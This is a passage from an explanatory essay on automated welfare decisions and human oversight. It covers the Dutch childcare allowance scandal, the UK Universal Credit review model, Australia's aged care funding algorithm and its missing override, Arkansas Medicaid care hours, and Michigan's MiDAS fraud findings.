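The parents received €10,000, so they would owe about €417. Under the all-or-nothing line they owe the whole €10,000, although they have proved almost 96% of the bill.

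In real cases, the gap could be even smaller. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, describes a case in which Toeslagen cited a difference of €115 to justify its decision on a whole year's allowance. In April 2019, the court ordered Toeslagen to pay the parent.

The all-or-nothing approach was also hardest on poorer families, because they had received more in benefits. For the same missing payment on a €12,000 childcare bill, a family at the highest benefit rate would have to return €11,520, and a family at the lowest rate about €4,000.

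Toeslagen defended its strictness in court by arguing that parents would have no financial reason to pay if it recovered only the missing contribution, since it could check few of them. The example shows that this argument had some merit. Suppose the nursery writes off the missing €500. Even if Toeslagen finds out, a proportional rule takes back only €417, which leaves the parents €83 better off than if they had paid in full. That is a reason to fine parents who cheat, but it does not justify taking the other €9,583 from parents who may simply have lost a receipt.

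This line of rulings also began with much worse cases. *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the Raad van State's review of its own rulings, reports that the first parents to appeal often had no proof of payment at all. Some had fallen victim to dishonest childminding agencies, and some had probably taken part in the abuse. In one case the parents could account for €1,600 of the €60,000 they had received. From late 2012 the court regularly applied the same reading of the law to parents who had paid most of their childcare costs. It now considers that reading appropriate where parents could not prove they had paid anything, but not where they could prove they had paid part of the cost.

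The allowance exists to help parents take paid work. Taking all of it back from parents who spent it on childcare so they could work defeats that purpose. This dogmatic rule came from people rather than software, because officials had interpreted an unclear law this way and judges had endorsed their interpretation.

### How the risk model chose applications

Toeslagen later used a scoring system, called the risk classification model, for childcare and rent allowances from April 2013 to November 2019. The state secretary for finance, Alexandra van Huffelen, explained how it worked in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament (*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021).

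Staff trained the model on thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. The model picked out features more common among the incorrect ones, such as a long distance between home and nursery, and gave the most weight to those that best separated the two groups. Each month, before payments went out, it scored every new application or change from 0 to 1. A small parental contribution often raised the score, because officials had found more mistakes where parents paid little. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% were below 0.2. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring cases as they had time for. *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the July 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), puts the number at 100.

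One of the model's few dozen indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and not having it raised the score. The two answers were nine points apart on the May 2018 scorecard, though the effect on the final score depended on the other indicators. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, so the model did not penalise dual nationality, contrary to common belief. Toeslagen included the indicator partly because its staff found more mistakes in applications from foreigners, and partly because a criminal group had recently brought people from Bulgaria to claim allowances in their names.

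Foreigners must be lawfully resident to qualify for the allowance, but no indicator in the model tested for that. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that using nationality in this way was unnecessary and discriminatory. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty correctly replied that scoring people by whether they are Dutch is scoring them by nationality.

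Amnesty also objects that the model was "self-learning", meaning that Toeslagen regularly retrained it on new cases, including cases the model had selected. This could have entrenched past mistakes. If an official lost a parent's documents and recorded the application as incorrect, the model may have learned to flag similar parents. But retraining also made the nationality indicator less predictive, because the model received more examples of correct applications from non-Dutch parents. Toeslagen removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 after it lost its predictive value.

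Removing it would not necessarily have made selection even-handed. Single parents, city dwellers, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest scores for childcare allowance that Toeslagen examined in late 2019. Van Huffelen thought this was partly because low-income families receive the largest allowances, but could not rule out bias. Toeslagen had evaluated the model's technical performance and financial returns over the years, but had not properly considered whom it was selecting.

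Some of the worst discrimination took place outside the model, when staff investigating organised fraud searched the records by nationality. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its handling of nationality data, as Nextens reports.

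The model cannot explain the whole scandal, because it was introduced too late and scored only provisional awards, before the year's final calculation. Toeslagen had begun systematic checks after 2009, and between 2009 and 2014 it demanded repayment of allowances it had paid from 2005 to 2009.

A family's expected loss depended on the chance that the model selected it, the chance that an official then found a fault, and the amount Toeslagen took back. In the example above, the all-or-nothing approach multiplied that amount by 24. Toeslagen had introduced the model to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments. Van Huffelen acknowledged that the checks often led to large repayments, because a small mistake could cost a family so much.

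### What the officials could have corrected

The officials who checked an application knew neither its score nor why the model had selected it. One advantage was that they couldn't defer to a high score. Experiments discussed later test whether Dutch civil servants do defer to a model's advice. But the officials also couldn't go straight to the doubtful item or tell parents what needed explaining. They tested the application against the legal requirements and, if they found something wrong, asked for documents. Parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often got no answer.

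Selection disadvantaged even parents who had made no mistake. Amnesty says it led to an immediate suspension of payments. According to Van Huffelen, it only delayed some payments: new applicants waited a month, and sometimes several, for their first payment, while existing claimants kept receiving their old amount but had to wait for any increase. Either delay could be serious for a family that had just taken on childcare to start a job.

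A careful official could have prevented some of the harm. Toeslagen sometimes lost documents or failed to record them properly, then reduced the allowance as if the parent had sent nothing. A second look at the file or a telephone call could have corrected that. An official could also have told parents exactly what was missing.

Officials had another chance to use their judgement when parents asked to repay in instalments they could afford. Toeslagen refused anyone whose debt it attributed to "deliberate intent or gross negligence". To decide that properly, officials would have had to look at what the parent had known and done. Instead, Toeslagen automatically applied the label to parents already marked as fraudsters if they owed more than €3,000, so that it could process thousands of requests faster. Parents with the label had to repay everything within 24 months. This was a crude form of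 hyper-rationalism, because Toeslagen used the size of a debt in place of a judgement about the parent's state of mind. Human review could have made a large difference at this stage, but Toeslagen had removed it.

No individual reviewer could have corrected the model's treatment of foreigners, because the pattern is visible only when someone compares all the selected applications with the rest. The data protection authority could have made that comparison, but in July 2017 the tax authority told it that nationality was not a selection criterion. The director of Toeslagen withdrew that statement in April 2019.

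An official who checked the file carefully would also have confirmed the €10,000 debt if the parents really could not prove the last €500. Only someone with authority to depart from the all-or-nothing approach could have helped them.

### The clause that parliament left out

A hardship clause might have supplied that authority. The Dutch parliament considered the general law on income-related allowances in 2004 and 2005. The Raad van State's advisory division, which comments on bills and is separate from its judges, warned that a system handling so many cases needed a hardship clause. The government did not follow the advice, and parliament rejected amendments to add one covering the right to an allowance.

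Parliament's deliberate choice to leave out a hardship clause harmed parents in two ways. Officials could not make exceptions for them, and judges later took that choice as a reason to read the law strictly.

Between 2008 and 2020 the court ruled in 1,591 childcare allowance cases, about 1,000 of which concerned parents whose allowance Toeslagen had set at zero. Judges in Rotterdam were already applying a proportional rule and wrote to the higher court about it. Judges from both levels discussed the letter in February 2014, but the higher court did not change its position for more than five years.

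The court had accepted the agency's reading of the law, and the finance ministry treated that acceptance as a reason not to change it. According to its later answers to Tweede Kamer members, the ministry discussed softening the policy in late 2012, but decided to follow the court after it ruled against a parent that December. A second attempt two years later led to talks between ministries but no change.

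The court changed course on 23 October 2019. Drahmann and Jongkind (2020), in a commentary on one of the rulings, summarise the change as a requirement that Toeslagen weigh the interests involved when it decides on an allowance. The court explained that the many cases over the years had made clear how severe the consequences were. One of the two parents who won that day had five children and a minimum income, and Nextens reports that Toeslagen had wanted tens of thousands of euros from her.

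The court based the new rulings on a provision of general administrative law that forbids decisions with disproportionate effects. Toeslagen therefore already had room for a milder result without any change to the allowance laws. The president of the court's administrative division, Van Ettekoven, later wrote that the court had treated the law as mandatory until 2019, and that mandatory law leaves no room for proportionality. The parliamentary inquiry of 2020 said the court should have set the law aside. That position is much more contentious, because it would also allow courts to set aside popular statutes. But the childcare law had never specified what partial payment should cost a parent, so the court could have reached the milder result much earlier by interpretation alone. In its review, the court accepted that it had waited too long, and apologised.

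In its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), a second parliamentary inquiry found failings in parliament, government and the courts.

### A better formula and a narrow exception

The first correction came two months after the rulings, when a decree, Staatscourant's *Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (2019), required Toeslagen to calculate the allowance in proportion to what parents had paid. In the government's example, parents who received €9,000 and left €500 of a €10,000 bill unpaid must repay €450.

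A computer can apply this rule to everyone, and parents do not have to persuade an official that they deserve mercy. This protects the family with the €500 gap better than a hardship clause would have.

Some cases will still defeat any formula, and a law of 2020 dealt with these. Its explanatory memorandum, the Tweede Kamer's *Wet hardheidsaanpassing Awir* (2020), describes four changes:

- Toeslagen must weigh the interests at stake, and its decisions may not have disproportionate effects.
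- An existing but narrower hardship clause now extends to cases in which the rules have effects that lawmakers neither foresaw nor intended.
- Parents can ask for compensation for old decisions that the normal five-year limit would have put out of reach.
- A safety net covers exceptionally distressing cases that the other measures do not resolve.

An advisory committee had suggested reopening only decisions worth at least €10,000 a year. The government lowered the threshold to €1,500, because a smaller sum can do just as much damage to a poor family. It also stopped using the "intent or gross negligence" label to refuse instalments. It promised to make more use of fines where it could prove intent or gross negligence, which addresses the worry about incentives by penalising the people who cheat.

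In a memo about rent allowance, the law firm De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek advises that officials can use the extended clause only in situations that the legislature did not foresee or intend. In the invented case of Ana, who fell ill abroad, the clause could exempt her from the eight-week limit if nobody had meant it for hospital patients, but not if lawmakers had debated such patients and decided to stop their money anyway.

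The clause might not have protected the childcare parents. In 2012 a government lawyer could have pointed out that parliament had heard a warning about unfair results and voted down a hardship clause, which makes those results hard to call unforeseen. The proportionality requirement is more useful here because it does not depend on what lawmakers had in mind.

It is unclear how often officials use the clause. A low number would be hard to interpret, as a low override rate is, unless Toeslagen also published how many people had asked for an exception and why it refused any requests.

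Later reforms have extended the same approach. Belastingdienst's *Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (2020) sets out when Toeslagen should reduce its demands for repayment, and also covers rent, healthcare and child allowances. The draft bill *Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb* (Internetconsultatie.nl) would strengthen citizens' protections in general administrative law.

Toeslagen also designed a replacement for the risk model and tried it on 500 rent allowance applications in late 2021. The replacement uses signals that staff chose from experience, such as an applicant changing the rent figure three times in quick succession. Officials know why they received a case, tell the applicant the reason, and can help them fill in the form. This kind of selection still faces opposition. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk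 of discrimination.

### Universal Credit: a human decides, but who gets checked?

In 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) confirmed that it was testing machine learning to choose which Universal Credit claims its staff should review. Universal Credit is the country's main means-tested benefit for people of working age. The department says a member of staff will always make the decision in these "targeted case reviews", according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

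The department had given a similar assurance about an earlier model for detecting fraud in Universal Credit. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal assessment from February 2024 that found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model referred for investigation and in the outcomes. The department had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment, partly because a human always made the decision.

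That safeguard can stop a wrong referral from becoming a wrong decision, but the claimant still has to go through the review. Claimants have 14 days to produce evidence, which may include documents that are years old, and they risk losing the benefit if they fail. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says the department carries out more than a million of these reviews a year, according to Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*. Only 21% find a payment error. At a million reviews a year, claimants have to justify a correct payment in about 790,000 of them.

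Selection systems elsewhere have done worse. Fortune (2024) reports Amnesty's finding that 90% of the cases opened by a Danish model used to find benefit recipients who had moved abroad were not fraudulent. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because many payment errors are honest mistakes.

The 21% also describes the existing review programme, so it does not measure the new model. It could even support the trial, because if better selection doubled the rate to 42%, the department could find the same number of errors with half as many reviews. But claimants would benefit only if the department then carried out fewer reviews, and it expects large savings from the programme. To judge the model, the department would need to compare it with a random sample of claims and publish how often, for different groups, the model selects people whose payments turn out to be correct.

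The department replies that the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion and that it supports vulnerable customers throughout the process. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, says existing safeguards and equality standards apply to the trial, and the department will consider alternatives if the model does not perform as expected. The department also says some selection criteria must stay secret to protect the benefit system.

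The Administrative Fairness Lab wants the department to review no one more than once a year, ask for fewer documents and better explain why it selected someone for review. Keeping the selection criteria secret rules out only part of the last request. The Dutch pilot suggests a workable compromise, since an official can tell a claimant that three changes of rent looked odd without publishing the full list of criteria.

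## Australian aged care: assessors who cannot change the result

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions promises that a member of staff will always decide a Universal Credit claim. Australian aged care also has a person at every stage. Since 1 November 2025, a trained assessor has interviewed older people who apply for government-funded care at home, and a second person, the assessment delegate, has formally made the decision. Neither may change the level of ongoing funding that an algorithm assigns, even if they are sure it is wrong.

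### From an interview to a funding level

Assessors work for organisations under contract to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. The contracts run for five years and are worth $1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's outline, *Aged care single assessment system*. The assessor visits or telephones the applicant, asks about their health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a structured digital questionnaire. The tool includes 11 established clinical tests, such as tests for memory and depression, which the assessor uses as needed.

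Two algorithms then process the answers. One decides whether the person qualifies for ongoing help and how much. Support at Home, the main programme, has eight funding levels, worth from $10,731 to $78,106 a year. A mistake of one level changes the person's funding by between $5,300 and $20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The other algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait for the money.

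The department says the tool is not artificial intelligence, because it follows written rules and does not learn from data as it runs. Its internal papers describe three layers of calculation. Joan, an invented applicant, is 84 and lives alone. She can move around her flat, but she cannot cook or shower safely. The first layer covers what she can and cannot do. The second covers how well her needs are already met, so the meals her daughter brings every evening count. The third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make her case more complex than those of people with similar abilities and help. Memory loss might be one such factor.

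Suppose the algorithm puts Joan at level 4, but the assessor thinks she needs level 5. Joan's daughter has told the assessor that she is exhausted and will not be able to keep coming. If no question in the tool captures the daughter's exhaustion, it cannot affect the level. The assessor still helps write Joan's support plan and approves some services, but only within the limits of the computed result (Social Mag, *Aide à domicile*, 2026).

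Anyone outside the department would struggle to work out what level Joan should get. The Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out the first two layers but omit the third, a set of regression equations (formulas that estimate the effect of each factor from earlier data). The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Commonwealth Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

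### How assessors lost the override

Before November 2025, clinical assessors gathered information and used their own judgement to approve home care packages, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*. The department at first planned to keep some of that judgement. HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site, reports that the department's May 2025 workforce guide allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's results, and the software had buttons for this.

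Papers released under freedom of information law show that in mid-October 2025 the department's officials were drafting notes on when an assessor could override a result. On 31 October, the day before the launch, they were due to publish a new version of the assessment manual. It limited overrides to residential care and a few short-term services, such as end-of-life care, so an assessor could not use one to move anyone from level 3 to level 4. The department planned to monitor the use of overrides and raise any breaches with the assessors' employers as part of managing their contracts, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first.

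In its talking points for the employers, the department said it had "clarified" when overrides were possible. It was blunter in a list of questions it expected from staff. One began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". Another was about whether the algorithm would consider hardship or other extenuating circumstances. In its suggested answer, the department described the three layers and said that people with similar characteristics and functional needs would receive the same funding. This closely fits the definition of hyper-rationalism, because the department answered a question about individual circumstances by listing what the tool measures.

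The department argued that section 81-10 of the Rules prescribes the criteria for each level and leaves no room to approve a different one. If that is right, the May guidance allowed something the law did not, and the department had to withdraw it. In the job-seeker case, the agencies had made the opposite mistake by ignoring a discretion that Parliament had created. But the aged care department had helped to create the rules it was citing. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, thought the department had misunderstood important parts of those rules and might misunderstand them even now. The department withheld its legal advice and much of the internal discussion from the released papers, so it is unclear whether anyone suggested changing the Rules to keep the override.

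### What the trials measured

The department told staff they could trust the algorithm because it drew on more than 22,000 assessments, which came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, reviewed the data for the department but not the model built from it. The firm considered whether the data were good enough for a system that would operate alongside human decisions about funding. Its remit did not include whether such a system would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker. It also advised that a classification system meant for funding should first run without directly affecting anyone's money.

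The trial was much smaller for some conditions than it was overall. Assessors used the depression test and the two incontinence tests in fewer than 3% of cases, or at most about 660 people each. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for taking them. Assessors also rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. One of the memory tests was designed for Indigenous Australians. When the department later ruled out overrides for First Nations people, it told assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests of this kind instead.

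The most useful evidence would be how often assessors changed the algorithm's results, and in which direction. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate committee that assessors could override the results for at least part of the tool's development. The department's talking points and prepared answers don't include figures on how often they did so. Any override rate would also need an outside check. For example, independent clinicians could reassess a sample of the same people.

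The department should still be able to make a similar comparison by running the final classification algorithm on its assessments from 2024-25 and checking the results against what the assessors approved. It completed more than 200,000 assessments that year, when human judgement still determined home-care approvals, and used them to revise the algorithm. It did not trial the final version before the launch, according to Senate hearing evidence reported by HelloCare (2026).

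Agreement with assessors would not prove that the algorithm is right, because assessors make mistakes too. According to the article in Hindustan Times, the best test is to record what care people at each level of need receive and whether they do well on it. There is no public evidence that the department has done this. Instead, experts looked at assessment answers and estimated how much support each person would need. The article also warns that errors in the 11 clinical tests compound when the algorithm combines them. For example, if an assessment used five tests and each had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five were right would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. An error in one test may not change the funding level, but an assessor who noticed one that did would be well placed to correct it.

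### Consistency, equity and limited money

The department's reasons for removing the override are consistency, equity and limited funds, and all three deserve to be taken seriously. Two people with the same needs should not receive different amounts because one had a more generous assessor. The Council of Elders (2026), which advises the government on aged care, noted that the previous arrangements had equity problems. An assessor visiting Joan can also see how an extra $10,000 would help her, but not how it would help someone else who needs care. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

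About 390,000 people had ongoing packages at that date. If overrides raised one in ten of them by a single level, the extra cost would be roughly $207 million to $780 million a year (39,000 people at $5,300 to $20,000 each). That is less than 2% of the $44 billion aged-care budget, but it would pay for many other people's care. Rebekha Sharkie, a member of parliament, pointed out that the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the previous financial year. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed a shortage of capacity among providers. If he is right, giving Joan more hours could mean fewer hours for someone else even if there is money to pay for them.

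The algorithm can only be as consistent as the people who enter the answers, which weakens the consistency argument. The Council of Elders reported in February 2026 that assessors were producing differing assessments because their training was inconsistent. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports that Anderson also found the department had not checked whether every assessor had the required clinical qualifications. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that when critics complained about the results, the department replied that the algorithm relies on what assessors enter. The department is right about this, but its reply is also a reason to let assessors correct the result.

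Banning overrides may also lead assessors to use their discretion in ways that are harder to see. An assessor who thinks level 4 is too low for Joan could describe her difficulties as slightly worse than they are. Nobody knows how common this is. When an assessor overrides a result, the software asks for a reason, so the department could check whether some assessors override too often or only ever raise levels. A few exaggerated answers would be much harder to detect. The department could therefore have allowed overrides and audited them, which would have protected consistency while still letting assessors correct mistakes.

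### What the Ombudsman found, and did not test

Politicians had been comparing the tool with Robodebt for months. Egan (2026), in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, reports that in February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care". Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* calls the comparison inexact because an assessor still interviews each person. The interview matters for the quality of the information, but it doesn't help much when the assessor disagrees with the result.

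In a report of 26 October 2026, Anderson concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Anderson also found that it had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, which had called for algorithms to be made public and for a body to audit automated decisions. Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written in an email that experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was not a black box model. The two descriptions are compatible because the formula was simple enough for outsiders to examine, but the department had not published all of it.

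According to UA.News, the government also gave the misleading impression that its trials and consultations had concerned the current model, when they had concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Ombudsman found no meaningful consultation on the current model.

One complaint in the report came from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease. The system gave her an expected wait of ten to eleven months despite her extensive needs. Delay is especially harmful with such a disease because the person may need far more care by the time the money arrives than the assessment found. This case does not show how often the priority algorithm makes such mistakes.

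No one has established how many of the algorithm's results are wrong. The Ombudsman did not test whether they were clinically correct or count the people who received a wrong one. Orange City Life reports that Anderson considered many of the outcomes inappropriate, but an error rate can't be calculated from complaints. In April, MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, had asked for an inquiry into the algorithm itself as well as the complaints (*Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm*, 2026). The government has since ordered an independent review of how the system sets funding and priority, and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027.

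The Ombudsman's case for an override holds even if the error rate is low. Any formula will sometimes be wrong, and the law prevents the people best placed to notice an error from correcting it. The error rate matters more for deciding how the override should work. A small specialist team might handle rare mistakes, but if mistakes are common, the department also needs to fix the algorithm.

### Reviews after the decision

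An older person who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days to ask in writing for a review. A department official told a Senate committee that about 800 people had asked for one since November 2025. Reviewers had finished 181 cases and changed the decision in 24 of them, or 13%.

The 13% figure does not measure the algorithm's error rate, because people choose whether to appeal and may not know the reasoning behind their score. The department's reading of the Rules also suggests that its reviewers have no more freedom than its assessors to choose a different level. If so, reviewers could correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire but would have to confirm a poor result that followed from accurate answers. The 13% could then be mostly input errors, while the cases that most needed human judgement remained among the other 87%.

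A separate process lets assessment delegates ask for corrections when they find an error in an assessment. The department changed how it corrects errors in June 2026, but HelloCare (2026) called this a modest administrative fix that did not restore human judgement. The aged-care consultant Lynda Henderson, who had worked on the tool's design as a member of an advisory group, said the system the department introduced fundamentally betrayed what the group had intended.

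Opponents of the algorithm have had more success in the Senate, where the government has no majority. In June 2026 the opposition Coalition proposed a bill to let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's results. It would also have required decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and given anyone assessed since the launch a right to a new assessment. In July the Senate passed a bill co-sponsored by the Greens to restore the override, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool* (2026). Assessors still could not replace a result when the Ombudsman reported in October.

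The Senate Community Affairs References Committee then supported the override as well. Its inquiry began three days after the launch and was due to report on 24 November 2026 (*Support at Home Program*, 2025). Instead, the committee issued an interim report with 19 recommendations and extended the inquiry by a year. It wants the law changed so that a person can intervene during the assessment, which would spare people the wait for a review. Labor senators have reserved their view until the final report.

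### The exceptional-circumstances route

The government prefers to create a separate process for unusual cases. In July 2026 it announced a procedure that lets assessors refer results they think are wrong to the department, according to UA.News. In October it announced another route, for people in exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. That route would be the system's main humanitarian provision for ongoing home care.

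Under the July procedure, the assessor starts the process and the department decides. It is unclear whether families will be able to use the January route without the assessor's help. This matters to people like Joan, whose assessor may have moved on by the time her daughter stops coming. It is also unclear what legal power the department will have to choose a different level, given its view that the Rules do not allow one. The government may have to change the Rules before the route can help anyone whose answers were recorded correctly.

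Anderson welcomed the October announcement but recommended a broader remedy, which would let delegates substitute their own decision whenever a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department noted this recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases.

Joan might not qualify as exceptional, because exhaustion like her daughter's is common in home care, even though level 4 was clearly wrong for her. Under the Ombudsman's test, she would only have to show that the result was wrong. The delegate could also correct it immediately, whereas a referral adds a wait. That wait could be long, since about 620 of the 800 existing reviews were still unfinished when the department gave its figures.

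The January route could still help, because a small team that sees every difficult case can compare them and might be more consistent than thousands of individual assessors. But a route for exceptions cannot fix a formula that regularly underestimates an ordinary need. If the algorithm gives too little weight to dementia, for instance, it will underestimate the needs of many people whose cases are typical.

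### Arkansas: the same change ten years earlier

Arkansas ran into this problem in 2016. The state pays for carers to visit disabled and older people on low incomes through Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme. Nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours of care they needed. The state worried that different nurses would give similar people different hours, so it introduced a formula. Nurses still visited and asked questions, but a computer used the answers to put each person in a category, which largely determined their hours.

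Colin Lecher described the results in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*, a 2018 article in The Verge. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help to get out of bed, had been receiving 56 hours of care a week until the formula cut this to 32. Her needs had not decreased, and the nurse who visited her could not change the result. In another case, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person's foot had been amputated. A nurse with discretion could have seen at once that this answer was literally correct but misleading.

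Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of several people who had lost hours of care. In 2017 a state judge temporarily stopped the state from using the formula to cut their care, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November. The judge permanently blocked the formula in 2018 because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. Like the Australian Ombudsman, the courts criticized how the government had introduced the system and did not measure how often it was clinically wrong. They also did not decide that a formula could never set someone's hours, or that nurses must make the final decision. Arkansas later replaced the formula with another method of assessment.

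The lawsuit revealed that the company that wrote the software had left out a calculation for diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. An exceptional-circumstances route would have been a slow way to find these errors, because each person would have had to prove that their own case was unusual. Nurses with an override could have restored the hours straight away. If they had also recorded their reasons, the state would have seen the same diagnoses recurring and could have checked the code without waiting for a lawsuit.

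In Arkansas, Dobbs knew that something had gone wrong because she could compare her 32 hours with the 56 she had received before. Someone applying for home care in Australia for the first time has no earlier result to compare, and may accept a level that is too low because they assume the assessor chose it.

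## Unemployment fraud in Michigan: decisions with and without a human

Nobody measured how many errors Arkansas's nurses would have caught if they had kept their discretion, but figures from Michigan come closer to such a measurement. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. When the agency later reviewed these cases, it reversed 85% of the fraud findings made by the computer alone and 44% of those in which an investigator had also taken part.

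### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

MiDAS compared what claimants told the agency with what their employers reported. The two could differ even when nobody had lied. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin who was paid every two weeks for a part-time job. She had to report her earnings weekly, so she divided each payment by two. If she earned $300 one week and $100 the next, for example, she would have reported $200 for each week. Her employer reported what she had earned each week, and the agency accused her of fraud because the figures differed. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

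In its December 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five claimants, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS handled a mismatch. The system sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had opted for electronic correspondence had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If no answer arrived in time, the system recorded that the person had knowingly misled the agency.

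Answering did not always help, because the form was multiple choice and some answers led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. The agency had written these rules as "logic trees", sequences of if-then steps, and MiDAS had no way to establish intent, which fraud requires. This was the same kind of hyper-rationalism that the Dutch benefits office showed when it used the size of a debt to decide who had been grossly negligent.

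The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five, received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but the agency did not tell them in the notices that it could accept a late appeal for good cause. If a claimant neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS arranged for the state and federal governments to hand over the claimant's tax refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of the claimant's wages.

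People had ordinary reasons for not replying. MiDAS processed cases from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology, and many of the people involved had probably stopped checking their agency accounts. Teddy Broe had stopped checking his because he no longer received benefits. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes his case and that of Grant Bauserman, who did appeal on time. The agency took Bauserman's tax refund anyway, and decided three months later that he had been entitled to his benefits.

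Michigan averaged wages, as Australia did in Robodebt, but over a three-month quarter. Khadija Cole's notice showed her earning exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks. The agency calculated an overpayment of $362 for every week, or $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of four times that total.

### What the reviews found

The first results came in 2016, when the agency reviewed more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone. It found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). The reviewed cases were less than half of the 53,633 that MiDAS had flagged as fraud (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016).

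In February 2016, the state auditor reported that only 8% of appealed fraud findings survived, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Many accounts, including States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), instead attribute the 93% to the auditor. The auditor's figure means that 92% of appealed findings did not survive, which is close to 93%, but it covers only people who appealed, and they may have had better cases than the rest.

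The agency then reviewed cases with "some level of staff involvement". It published interim results in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and final figures for both groups that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
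| Computer only, first batch (2016) | More than 20,000 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, interim (May 2017) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer only, final (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final (August 2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

Going by the final figures, investigators might have prevented about 16,500 false findings if they had handled the computer-only cases too (41% of 40,195). This estimate assumes that the two groups of cases were alike, but the agency did not divide them at random. The estimate would be too high if investigators received cases with more evidence, such as a former employer's complaint, in which a fraud finding was more likely to be right. It would be too low if they received the more difficult cases.

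The 22,589 cases also leave out any flagged claim that an investigator cleared, because the agency reviewed only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty. The 44% is therefore the share of the investigators' accusations that failed, and it doesn't measure how often they corrected the computer.

Even the sorting of cases into the two groups is uncertain. In May 2017 the agency counted a little over 20,000 computer-only cases and about 28,000 with staff involvement. By August, its count of computer-only cases had almost doubled, and its count of cases with staff involvement had fallen by about 5,000. The agency did not explain the change when it announced the final figures.

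The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. These people still owed the overpayment, but not the penalty, which could be four times as large. In other cases the agency could no longer prove anything, because the US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging and employers often would not supply weekly figures. A few of the people it cleared may have committed fraud.

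With all these reservations, a very large share of the accusations were wrong even after a member of staff had acted on the case.

### What the staff saw and did

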